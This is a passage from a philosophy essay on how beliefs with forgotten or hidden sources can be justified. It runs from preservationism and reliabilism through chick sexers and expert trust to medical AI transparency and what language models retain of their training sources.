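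The best argument for letting the past count is that ordinary reasoning takes time. Someone who reaches the last line of a long calculation is no longer thinking about the first, and her confidence in the result depends on work she can't now inspect. Thomas Kelly, who rejects preservationism but favors historical theories, imagines two diners working out a 20% tip. One starts from a bill of $15.50 and correctly arrives at $3.10. The other starts from a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake, and also arrives at $3.10. If both then forget the bill, they may be in exactly the same state of mind, yet only the careful diner seems justified. A time-slice theorist has to say they are equally justified, and that the careless diner's fault lies entirely in the past.

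### What the believer has now

Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, accept that kind of result. They hold that two people who are exactly alike mentally are equally justified in the same beliefs. They prefer a version of this view called evidentialism, on which justification depends entirely on the person's evidence.

They think the *Times* reader has plenty of evidence even after forgetting the article. Her recollection may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence. She has probably heard many times that vegetables are healthy, and she has good reason to think her memory is generally accurate. If she had no such evidence, they doubt that her belief would be justified. This is reasonable for broccoli, but it is harder to apply to an isolated fact such as a dose, where the pharmacist may have little besides the number and her confidence in it.

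The *Enquirer* reader has the same evidence, so evidentialists must count her as justified too. This makes it look as if she improved her belief by forgetting its source. Feldman and Conee hold instead that if she is normally careful about her sources, the fact that she retains a belief is some evidence for it. On their account, her memory of the tabloid canceled that support until she forgot it.

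In Feldman and Conee's most persuasive example, a woman got her belief that broccoli is healthy from the *Enquirer* and her belief that peas are healthy from the *Times*, but has forgotten both sources. If Goldman is right, only her belief about peas is justified. But she has no way to tell the two beliefs apart, and it would be absurd for her to give up one and keep the other. Feldman and Conee agree with Goldman that she doesn't *know* that broccoli is healthy, because her belief, though reasonable and true, is true by accident given where she got it.

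One objection is that a person's trust in her own memory also needs support. Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive*, points out that any evidence that her past beliefs were mostly accurate would have to come from memory, so using it to support memory would be circular. Michael Huemer objects instead that if someone adopts a belief through wishful thinking on Monday and has forgotten this by Tuesday, it is hard to see why forgetting should have made the belief justified.

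Sakuragi defends time-slice theories by questioning the story. He argues that keeping a belief takes a set of connected dispositions, and that someone who loses every ground for a belief usually loses the belief as well. So a person who still holds a well-founded belief after forgetting its source probably also retains other things that support it, while a belief from a bad source may lack that support. This may well be how memory usually works, but the difficulty remains because people sometimes retain isolated facts, and a theory of justification ought to cover those too.

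### No reason to change one's mind

Another defense of the *Enquirer* reader is that she has no reasonable alternative to keeping her belief. Barnett examines this argument in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* using the example of Maria, who decided last year, for bad reasons, that Dean Martin was Italian. She has forgotten the reasons and has no grounds for doubt. On this argument, it would be unreasonable for her to drop the belief for no reason, so she may keep it, and if she may keep it, it is justified.

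Barnett thinks that this argument describes Maria's options too narrowly. Over the whole year, her best option was never to form the belief, and so not to have it now. Given that she did form it, keeping it is better than dropping it arbitrarily, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have it. He compares her to a driver who is about to change lanes illegally in a tunnel. If the driver changes lanes, she should accelerate to avoid disrupting traffic even more, but she should really stay in her lane and not accelerate. Barnett offers this tentatively. His reply shows that one can still fault Maria's belief for its past, but it doesn't help her decide what to do today, when she can only keep the belief or drop it.

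Epistemic conservatives consider Maria justified, not just excused. Gilbert Harman and Matthew McGrath argue that merely believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it, unless she has a reason to stop. McGrath describes such beliefs as "innocent until proven guilty." Harman's reason was practical, since storing the evidence for every belief would clutter the mind. The theory is historical because earlier belief counts, but the quality of the earlier evidence doesn't matter, so both broccoli believers are justified.

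Critics object that conservatism seems to count support twice, because someone who remembers her evidence for a claim would have both the evidence and the fact that she already believes it. McGrath answers that two sufficient supports needn't add up to a stronger one. Another limitation matters more to a listener: the fact that Sally already held her belief about broccoli yesterday may entitle her to keep it, but it gives nobody else a reason to share it unless her beliefs tend to be true.

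### The purpose of criticism

Dogramaci noticed that philosophers on both sides mostly appeal to intuition, and that their intuitions conflict. His example is Joe, a coffee addict who came to believe that coffee is healthy because he wanted it to be, and who has forgotten how this happened. If Joe's belief is now rational, he has laundered an irrational belief by forgetting where it came from. If it is still irrational, he is stuck with it, because he has no reason to change it, and his later thinking will partly build on it.

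Dogramaci tries to break the deadlock by asking why people call one another irrational. They could warn others about a bad source by saying that it is unreliable. But telling people that they are unreliable doesn't always change how they think. A gambler who believes that a losing streak makes a win more likely may look at her record of losses and conclude that she is about to win. Calling her irrational can influence her even when evidence doesn't. Dogramaci suggests that the purpose of such criticism is to push people to form beliefs more reliably, which makes it safer to believe what they say.

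Calling Joe's present belief irrational would not achieve this. He can't connect the belief to wishful thinking, so he wouldn't learn to avoid it. If someone told him where the belief came from, he would have a reason to doubt it without any further criticism. People who know the story can criticize what he did originally. Since criticizing the surviving belief has no use, Dogramaci concludes that the belief is rational.

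The argument's weak point is the step from what it is useful to call irrational to what really is irrational. Dogramaci acknowledges that the argument is neither deductively valid nor inductively strong, and he defends the step as the simplest account of how people came to have the concept. He also considers Sneaky, who remembers her wishful thinking but pretends to have forgotten it. He allows that people should criticize both Joe and Sneaky when they can't tell them apart, and should spare Joe only when they can. Listeners usually can't tell the two apart. Although Dogramaci forgives Joe completely, he agrees that Joe doesn't know that coffee is healthy and that others shouldn't trust what he says about it.

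### Justification that memory creates

Goldman thought one advantage of reliabilism was that it properly accounts for how a belief's past affects its justification. Frise argues in *Reliabilism's Memory Loss* that it doesn't always do so. Psychologists have found that memory seldom works like an archive and often reconstructs the past, making a best guess from stored fragments, general knowledge and whatever prompted the recollection.

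Frise imagines Rico, who formed a belief for no good reason and has kept it. Later, Rico's memory also reconstructs the same claim without using the old belief. Either retention or reconstruction alone would be enough to make him believe it. Goldman had allowed that a belief can have several lines of ancestry and that only one of them needs to be sound throughout. So if reconstruction is reliable, memory has created justification for Rico's previously unjustified belief, and the belief's bad origin makes no difference.

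A reliabilist could object that the old, preserved belief is the one that counts, or that reconstruction is unreliable when it doesn't draw on any beliefs. Frise replies that nobody would raise these objections about testimony. If a credible person independently told Rico the same thing, his belief would become justified despite its past. The comparison is helpful, but the credible person brings in new information, whereas memory has only what Rico has already taken in. If the *Enquirer* reader reconstructed her belief from scraps of the same tabloid article, she would be no more likely to be right. Reconstruction can help her only if it draws on something better than the article.

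### Believers with no past

All these theories are easier to compare when a believer has no history to consult, as with Vic, the demon's mental copy of Ric. Donald Davidson described a similar creature in 1987. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body, and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home and appears to recognize Davidson's friends.

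Davidson used the story to make a point about meaning. He argued that Swampman can't recognize anyone, since he has never met anyone, and that his words don't mean what Davidson's meant, since he never learned them. If he is right, Swampman has no beliefs about broccoli, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are justified. Anyone who uses Swampman to test theories of justification has to assume that Davidson was wrong, or that Swampman would gain such beliefs after living among people for a while. Vic's case raises the question more directly, because he has beliefs by stipulation.

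Evidentialists can easily answer that Vic is exactly as justified as Ric. Preservationism doesn't apply to Vic, because he has no earlier justification to preserve. Frise uses a twin like Vic to pose a dilemma for preservationists. If they deny that the twin is justified, they must explain why, when he has made no mistake and his situation seems to him just as the original's does. If they accept that he is justified, then something other than preservation justifies him, and it might justify the original as well. Conee and Feldman later suggested that the justifier could be a disposition to recall the claim as something one knows.

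More oddly, conservatism gives Vic no justification at his first instant, because he has no earlier beliefs. A moment later it gives him some justification, though nothing in his mind has changed.

For reliabilists, whether Vic's beliefs are justified depends on what produced them. On Goldman's 1979 wording, only processes inside the believer count, and none of these produced Vic's first beliefs. Frise suggests supposing that the demon mostly gives its creations true beliefs about the past. He thinks reliabilists would then want to count those beliefs as justified. This reasoning doesn't apply to the lightning, which has no tendency to produce beliefs, true or false.

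Yet Swampman would be as good a person to ask about philosophy as Davidson. He would give the same answers, and they would be right just as often, except when they concerned what he had done. The patient could likewise get the correct dose from the pharmacist's accidental duplicate. A listener mostly needs to know whether Swampman's answers are accurate, which is a separate question from whether he is justified in believing them.

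### Forgetting an origin and discovering a bad one

None of the theories above treats the retired pharmacist's forgetting as a defeater in itself, but learning that a belief had a bad origin can be one. If she discovers that she got the figure from a poster whose doses a prankster had filled in at random, she should stop relying on the figure.

Many cases fall in between. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He had studied at Oxford, where people tended to accept it, and he realized that he would probably have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard. People often make the same point as an accusation, as in "You only believe that because of where you grew up." Roger White examined such challenges in 2010 and doubted that learning the cause of a belief undermines it in any special way. When learning the cause does matter, it matters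 for familiar reasons, such as that the believer's evidence was weaker than she thought or that equally competent people disagree with her.

In a 2018 paper on irrelevant influences, Katia Vavova drew the most useful distinction for beliefs with forgotten origins. She argued that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Lacking independent reason to think they are reliable isn't enough, since that standard would soon lead them to doubt nearly everything, including perception. The pharmacist who learns about the prankster has reason to expect that her figure is wrong, because few numbers picked at random would be right, whereas the pharmacist who can't remember her source only lacks one kind of reassurance.

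A person can also learn something about a source after she has forgotten which of her beliefs came from it. Frise describes Brown, who once learned a fact from a textbook called *United States History* and has forgotten that it came from there. She now discovers that the book is mostly false. If this discovery defeats her belief, she has lost her justification because of a connection she can't recall. If it doesn't, her belief still gets its justification from a book she knows is mostly false.

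Part of this problem disappears if defeat comes in degrees. Suppose Brown remembers reading the book and thinks that about a tenth of her beliefs about American history came from it. She can't tell from the news which beliefs to drop, but she should expect fewer of them to be true, so she has a reason to be slightly less sure of each one.

### Averaging over sources

A listener who meets both broccoli believers faces Brown's problem from the outside, because they say the same thing with the same confidence and neither can tell him where she learned it. He can reasonably believe either of them if he has good evidence about speakers like them. Barnett makes a similar point about Tamron, who believes Al's forecast of rain. Al is a crank, but Tamron has every reason to think he is an expert meteorologist, so it would be stubborn of her not to believe him. To decide how confident to be, the listener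 still needs to know how often beliefs of this kind are true.

Suppose that 80% of the beliefs in a person's memory came from sources that are right 95% of the time, and the other 20% came from sources that are right 55% of the time. If memory hasn't altered them, the probability that a given stored belief is true is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.76 + 0.11 = 0.87.$$

The listener should therefore be 87% confident in what either woman says. That is too low for the *Times* reader, whose belief came from a source that is right 95% of the time, and much too high for the *Enquirer* reader, but he can't correct either error without knowing which woman read which paper. Out of 1,000 such beliefs, 130 will be false, and 90 of those will come from the poor sources.

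How much he loses by not knowing the origins depends on what is at stake. If he needs to be only 80% sure, he can accept everything the speaker remembers, and knowing the origins would only help him avoid some errors. If he needs to be 90% sure, as he might for a dose, he can't accept any of it on her word alone, though he could have accepted 800 of the 1,000 beliefs if he had known their origins.

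The 80% refers to what she still believes, which may differ from what she originally accepted. She might once have accepted equal numbers of claims from good and bad sources, with 75% of all the claims being true. If she later dropped three out of every four claims from the bad sources and none from the good ones, exactly 80% of the remaining claims would come from good sources, and 87% of them would be true. This supports Feldman and Conee's suggestion that a careful person's retaining a belief is evidence for it, but much depends on her being careful, which the listener would have to find out.

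The figure of 87% applies to beliefs with forgotten origins only if people forget good and bad sources equally often. Suppose the speaker forgets where she learned something 10% of the time when the source was good and 50% when it was bad, perhaps because she notes down a reference only when she thinks it worth citing. Of 1,000 beliefs, she will have forgotten the origins of 80 from good sources and 100 from bad ones. About 73% of those 180 beliefs will be true, compared with 87% of all 1,000, so her failure to remember is evidence against what she says.

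A listener rarely knows any of these proportions, and he may not even be able to guess them for a language model that learned from both good and bad pages. But he could still estimate the average if he could check a fair sample of the speaker's beliefs with forgotten origins and count how many were true. He wouldn't need to trace any of them to its source.

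## Trusting a reliable source whose workings are hidden

A speaker's track record can show that she is usually right without showing how she does it. Philosophers first asked whether the speaker herself can be justified in beliefs that come from a reliable process she knows nothing about.

### The clairvoyant and his neighbor

In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance being possible or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for this. Simple reliabilism counts the belief as justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour objected that Norman is irrational to hold it, since from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

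Reliabilists can easily deal with another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Samantha, because she has a defeater: strong evidence that the President is somewhere else. Norman's case is harder because he has no such evidence. Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have a reason for doubt, because if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that his odd convictions kept turning out to be true. In 1992 Goldman added that people judge beliefs by comparing how they were formed with a mental list of good and bad ways of forming them, and that clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. This may explain why people disapprove of Norman, but doesn't show that they are right to. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several recent reliabilist replies fail, and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, meaning a reason to doubt how a belief arose. Zalabardo, in *BonJour,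 Externalism and the Regress Problem*, rejects the objection itself because it depends on a questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

Suppose that Norman's neighbor has written down 200 of his reports about the President, later checked them against the news, and found that 190 were right. Like Norman, she has no idea how he knows. But BonJour's complaint was that Norman had no reason to think his belief true, and her record gives her a good one, of the same kind that people have for trusting a barometer they don't understand. Evidentialists and reliabilists can therefore agree that she may believe his next report. Until she shows Norman the record, she is better justified in believing his reports than he is.

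Some of the difficulty remains because Norman's power works only under certain conditions, and his neighbor doesn't know what they are. If it fails whenever the President is abroad, she can learn this from her notebook only if it covers some foreign trips. She should also check that Norman isn't just saying "Washington" every day, which would make him right fairly often without any special power.

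### What chick sexers can explain

Philosophers often cite chick sexers as a real case like Norman's. Egg producers employ them to separate day-old female chicks from the males, which will never lay eggs. In the usual story, the sexers are extremely accurate but have no idea how they do it. Some versions add that they think they rely on sight but actually rely on smell.

The story has some basis. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often can't explain their decisions, and quotes one who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." But the basic method is known, and Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe it without any reference to smell. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He opened each chick's vent and, under magnification and a 200-watt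 bulb, looked for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead, which is usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson could circle the bead on photographs, and he agreed with a sketch of the difference.

Biederman and Shiffrar then tested how much of the skill they could put into words. They showed 36 novices 18 pictures of chicks' genitals, including many rare and difficult types, and the novices classified about 60% correctly. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that told them where to look and what shapes to look for, and their accuracy rose to 84%. The others tried again without the sheet and did slightly worse. Five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures, probably because they were used to live birds, whose beads they could move by pressing. The instructed novices tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals.

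So a few sentences can convey much of the visual skill, though not the handling of a live chick. The rest, mainly recognizing rare types, takes years to learn. Horsey argues that experts in such cases use learned cues that they can't observe themselves using, much as most people can't say how they recognize a chair.

A hatchery can trust its chick sexers without knowing how they tell males from females. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right at least 35 times in 36, or about 97.2% of the time, to avoid losing money. Five professional sexers said that their best accuracy averaged 99.4%, at 960 chicks an hour. They reported these figures themselves, but hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on them. Sexers who disagreed about a chick could cut it open to check.

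Relying on unexplained skill is risky in unusual cases. Experienced bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz." Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognized. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

A patient whose two doctors disagree can't settle the matter as easily as a hatchery can. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between disagreeing experts. Only some of these require access to an expert's reasons or to the history of her belief.

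| Evidence | Does the layperson need the expert's reasons or history? |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Yes, the reasons |
| Agreement from other experts | Partly: he needs some idea of whether they reached their views independently |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Not for the particular belief, though credentials reflect the expert's training |
| Interests and biases | Not the reasons, but he needs facts about her situation, such as who pays her |
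| Past track record | No |

Arguments are less useful to a layperson than they look, because he usually can't judge the premises. He can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise. But Goldman warns that quick, polished replies may show only practice in debating.

Goldman also works out exactly when agreement counts. Suppose expert $X$ believes a claim $H$, and then $Y$ agrees. The agreement supports $H$ further only if

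$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees},\, H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees},\, H \text{ false}).$$

In the earlier example, one pharmacist's answer made the odds 9 to 1 in favor of 40 mg. If a second pharmacist would agree 80% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, her agreement adds no evidence. But if she would agree 90% of the time when the first was right and only 30% of the time when the first was wrong, her agreement triples the odds to 27 to 1. The second pharmacist could be useful in this way by listening to the first's reasons and looking for mistakes in them, without starting from scratch.

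A layperson can use evidence of bias without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference is a reason to check who funded a study, but it doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were wrong, since the companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study.

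Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. But by definition, a layperson can't judge claims in the expert's field, so it is unclear how he could tell which of her past claims were true. Goldman answers that a claim can be beyond his judgment at one time and within it at another. He gives the example of the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000, most people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself, anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If an astronomer keeps making predictions like this and they keep coming true, people can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something they don't.

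Similarly, someone who doesn't know why his air conditioner has stopped can still see that the mechanic's remedy works. Lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has thousands of possible answers. Goldman adds that once people have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust those whom the verified experts train or recommend. But he admits that a layperson can only occasionally find the records he needs. A juror, for instance, cannot investigate the past testimony of the experts in front of him.

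A dose limit is harder to check than an eclipse prediction because a single patient can't observe whether the limit is right. A patient who takes 60 mg of citalopram for a month and feels fine has learned very little about whether 40 mg is the right limit, which depends on small risks across many people. Checking anyone's past answers about doses therefore requires trusting the people who ran the trials and wrote the labels.

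### Indicators outside the algorithm

Scientists face a similar problem with computer simulations, which can take more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, build on Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she doesn't know all of its steps that matter for justifying the result, and essentially opaque if human limitations make it impossible for her to know them. Durán and Formanek's response is computational reliabilism, on which a researcher is justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if the simulation is reliable. She can judge its reliability by four indicators that don't require following the calculation:

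- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted that it would affect 5 to 10% more of the population.
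- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Techniques that worked in earlier programs lend credibility to a new one.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak indicator by itself.

Under ordinary reliabilism, a believer doesn't have to show that her method is reliable. Durán and Formanek, however, require a researcher to have reasons for trusting the indicators, though they don't say where this chain of reasons ends. Their requirement puts her in the position of Norman's neighbor rather than Norman.

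Later versions of the theory cover machine learning. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) hold in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. Taken literally, this raises the problem of Norman again, because a doctor who knew nothing about a system would be justified in accepting its output as long as the system happened to be reliable. The indicators help her only if she, or someone she has reason to trust, knows about them.

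In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, sound scientific practice, and scrutiny by the wider community. His main medical example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

On technical performance, Durán points out that the system uses best-first search, which follows the most promising links first and had already worked well in similar networks. As for scientific practice, its designers built in established knowledge about how diseases, genes and drugs are related, and physicians and chemists contributed expertise. Durán contrasts it with an imagined system that only looks for patterns in data. He thinks that if that system had suggested baricitinib, researchers would have needed to fit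 the suggestion into existing knowledge and run clinical trials before believing it. Soon after the researchers announced their result, other scientists warned that baricitinib might weaken patients' defenses against viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Large randomized trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospitalized patients, and the FDA approved it for some of them in 2022.

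This is a success for the system but limited support for the theory. The indicators gave researchers good reason to test baricitinib, but a doctor who prescribes it now relies on the trials, which would be just as convincing if the drug had been chosen at random. BenevolentAI also isn't very opaque, since it can show the links that led to a drug, such as baricitinib's effect on a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

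A language model that answers questions about doses would be a better test, because patients may act on its answers before anyone checks them. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that most users know neither what data a model learned from nor how it produces its answers, which makes it hard for them to trust it to the right degree. Computational reliabilism implies that they could do so without this knowledge if they had good indicators of its reliability. These might include tests of the model's answers about doses, reviews by pharmacists and reports of past errors, but patients would need access to them.

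### The demand for transparency

Supporters of transparency want to see how a system gets from its input to its output. A program called LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a complex system's behavior around a single case. If the system diagnoses flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Research on pneumonia provides one of the best arguments for examining how a model reaches its predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project that trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. If a doctor had used the prediction to send them home, some could have died. A more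 accurate neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would have made the mistaken prediction look correct, because those records contained the pattern too.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They trust both drugs because studies have shown that they work. London also argued that medical explanations are often wrong, so insisting on them can lead doctors to prefer a plausible system to an accurate one. A trial reported in 1989 supports this worry. Doctors had been giving certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that these often come before sudden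 death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients died more often on two of them than on a placebo.

One reply is that drugs go through randomized trials, whereas developers have often tested medical algorithms only on old records. London could agree, because he wants careful testing of algorithms too. A trial of whether patients do better when doctors follow the pneumonia model might well have exposed the model's mistake about asthma, though by harming some of the people in the trial.

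Another reply is that a drug is the same molecule everywhere, while an algorithm may depend on local habits and its developers may change it. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was reportedly successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Its agreement with doctors didn't carry over, although this doesn't show whether Watson or the local doctors were right.

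Knowing how something works also helps people predict exceptions. Doctors know which enzymes break down citalopram, so they can expect problems if a patient also takes a drug that blocks those enzymes, even if nobody has tested the two together. London's comparison leaves out how much doctors rely on such partial knowledge, including for drugs whose main effect they can't explain.

Durán thinks transparency can also mislead, and gives a face classifier as an example. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán argues that examining the network would only reveal which facial features it used, and couldn't justify calling anyone a criminal on the basis of their face. He is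 right that accuracy on those photographs wasn't enough, but his conclusion about transparency is too strong. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the network might have learned that the non-criminals were more likely to be smiling. If so, finding out which features it used would have quickly discredited it.

### Which answers to count

Everything so far has assumed that a source has a definite rate of being right. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman challenged this assumption in 1998 with the generality problem. Suppose Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind her belief can be classed as seeing, as seeing a nearby object in good light, or as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types aren't equally reliable, so a reliabilist can't say how well justified her belief is without choosing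 one. If the type is too broad, such as "seeing," a glimpse in the fog justifies a belief as well as a close look does. If each type is so narrow that it covers only a single belief, its reliability is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false, so every true belief is justified.

A patient who asks a model for the maximum dose of a rare drug has the same problem. Suppose that testers have checked 10,000 of the model's answers, with these invented results:

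| Class | Answers checked | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by this model | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |
| Answers on drug doses | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Answers on rare drugs | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Answers on doses of rare drugs | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The answer he receives belongs to all four classes. If he needs to be 95% sure, the top line supports accepting it and the others don't. He can't choose the narrower of the two middle classes, because some answers on doses concern common drugs and some answers on rare drugs concern side effects, so neither class contains the other. The last class fits his question best, but its four answers are far too few to estimate a rate.

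Real experts are also more reliable in some classes of case than in others. Biederman and Shiffrar's professional chick sexers scored 72% when each picture counted equally. When the researchers weighted the pictures by how common each type of chick was, the expected score rose to 84%. The professionals never misclassified the most common types, but all five got the same unusual female wrong.

William Alston thought that the relevant type of process is the one actually operating in the believer's mind, which is a matter for psychology. This may help a philosopher decide whether Smith is justified, but it doesn't help a listener who can't see inside the source. Ferrario and colleagues tie reliability to a task. This narrows the choice of type but doesn't settle it, because "answering medical questions" and "stating doses of rare drugs" could both describe what the model is doing for the patient.

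The patient's problem is easier than the philosopher's because he only wants to predict whether this answer is correct. He should use whatever he knows about the question that affects the answer's chance of being right. The drug's rarity matters in the invented results, so he should not rely on the 96%. The day of the week almost certainly doesn't matter, so he can ignore it even though "answers given on Tuesdays" is also a class.

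Some knowledge of how a source works makes it easier to predict where the source will be less reliable. Someone who knows that chick sexers look at the bead can predict, before counting any mistakes, that they will do worse on chicks whose beads have an unusual shape. If people know that a model learned from text, they can suspect that it will do worse on drugs that few documents mention.

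## What a trained model keeps and can report of its sources

Knowing that a model learned from text helps people guess where it will be weak, but it doesn't tell them which text a particular answer came from. Much of that information is lost during training, but some remains, and researchers have tested how much of it a model can report.

### How a fact enters the weights

Training consists of a great many small shifts to the weights. If $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $x^{(t)}$ for the next passage of text, the simplest version of one shift is

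$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P(x^{(t)};\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes the passage more probable, and the small number $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. A page about citalopram changes weights that also help to predict pages about other antidepressants, and the next page changes many of the same weights again. The finished weights differ from the initial ones by the sum of all these shifts. In this respect they resemble a bank balance, which depends on every deposit but doesn't list them.

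Suppose the words "the maximum daily dose of citalopram is" occur 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "40 mg" 900 times and "60 mg" 100 times. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the model predicts best by giving "40 mg" a probability of 0.9, the value of $p$ that maximizes $900\log p + 100\log(1-p)$. This probability is the same whether the 900 instances came from the FDA or from an internet forum.

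Real training only approximates this, but frequency matters. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers further trained models on 40 sentences about each person in a set, varying how often the sentences linked each of two rival candidates to a keyword. In all nine runs, linking a candidate to the keyword more often made the model more likely to prefer that candidate later. The average effect was about ten times as large in one model family as in another.

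A model can favor a true answer over a false one even when both appear equally often in its training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would favor the correct solution half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights favored the correct solution 59% of the time, though the smallest models did no better than chance. Correct solutions probably had an advantage because they follow shared rules, while a model has to memorize each random error separately. Dose limits follow no such rules, so a model has less basis for choosing between a right figure and a wrong one that appeared equally often.

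Training doesn't separately reward a model for retaining where a claim came from, but it can reward using source information that appears in the text. If pages headed "2010 label" give 60 mg and later pages give 40 mg, a model predicts both doses better by using the heading. This helps while the heading is in the model's input, but a patient's question has no heading, so the model has to answer from whatever training on all those pages left in its weights.

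### How people remember sources

People also lose sources more easily than facts. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues argued in 1993 that memories don't usually come labeled with their origin, so people infer it when they need it, from qualities such as how vividly they can picture the scene. The researchers called this source monitoring. If the retired pharmacist could dimly picture a projector screen, she might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that she had learned the 40 mg limit in a lecture.

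In 2018 Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra argued that people have episodic memory, the memory of particular events in their lives, largely because it helps them back up what they tell others. A traveler who says that a bridge is out is more convincing if she can add that she saw it fall. On this proposal, people keep some record of how they know things partly because listeners ask. A language model's basic training has no equivalent of that listener, since a model can predict text very well without being able to explain where it learned anything.

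Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the narrower task of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six models. For each word pair, the model either copied the second word from the user or made one up, and was then asked which it had done. When asked immediately, the models recognized their own words every time. When asked after a block of pairs, they were right about 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

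Without feedback, the figures were 76% and 38%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. People make a similar error with word pairs, often mistaking something they imagined for something they perceived. The models made these errors about words from earlier in the same conversation. The source of a fact learned in training is even harder to identify, because the model has no transcript of its training when it answers.

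### Traces of training order

The weights keep some history of training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) further trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six datasets in sequence, each with questions and answers about different famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They then asked about these strings and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could tell people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy. This held for people left out of the probe's training, and the model's confidence didn't fully explain the result.

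The trace seems to reflect how recently and how often something appeared in training more than when it first appeared. When the researchers repeated an early dataset at the end, the people in it looked like the most recent ones. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The trace was much weaker for individual training questions than for people. The probe reached only about 60% accuracy on the questions, and mixed training removed that signal entirely.

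The researchers also taught a model to report this information. They trained another copy in two stages, then trained it further to name the stage in which a string had appeared. On strings left out of that further training, it was right 79.8% of the time. Whether a model can use the trace without such training is an open question. Even a perfect report of this kind would be of little help to a patient, because developers usually mix old and new documents in training, so the outdated 60 mg figure could have come last.

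### Whether training favors reliable sources

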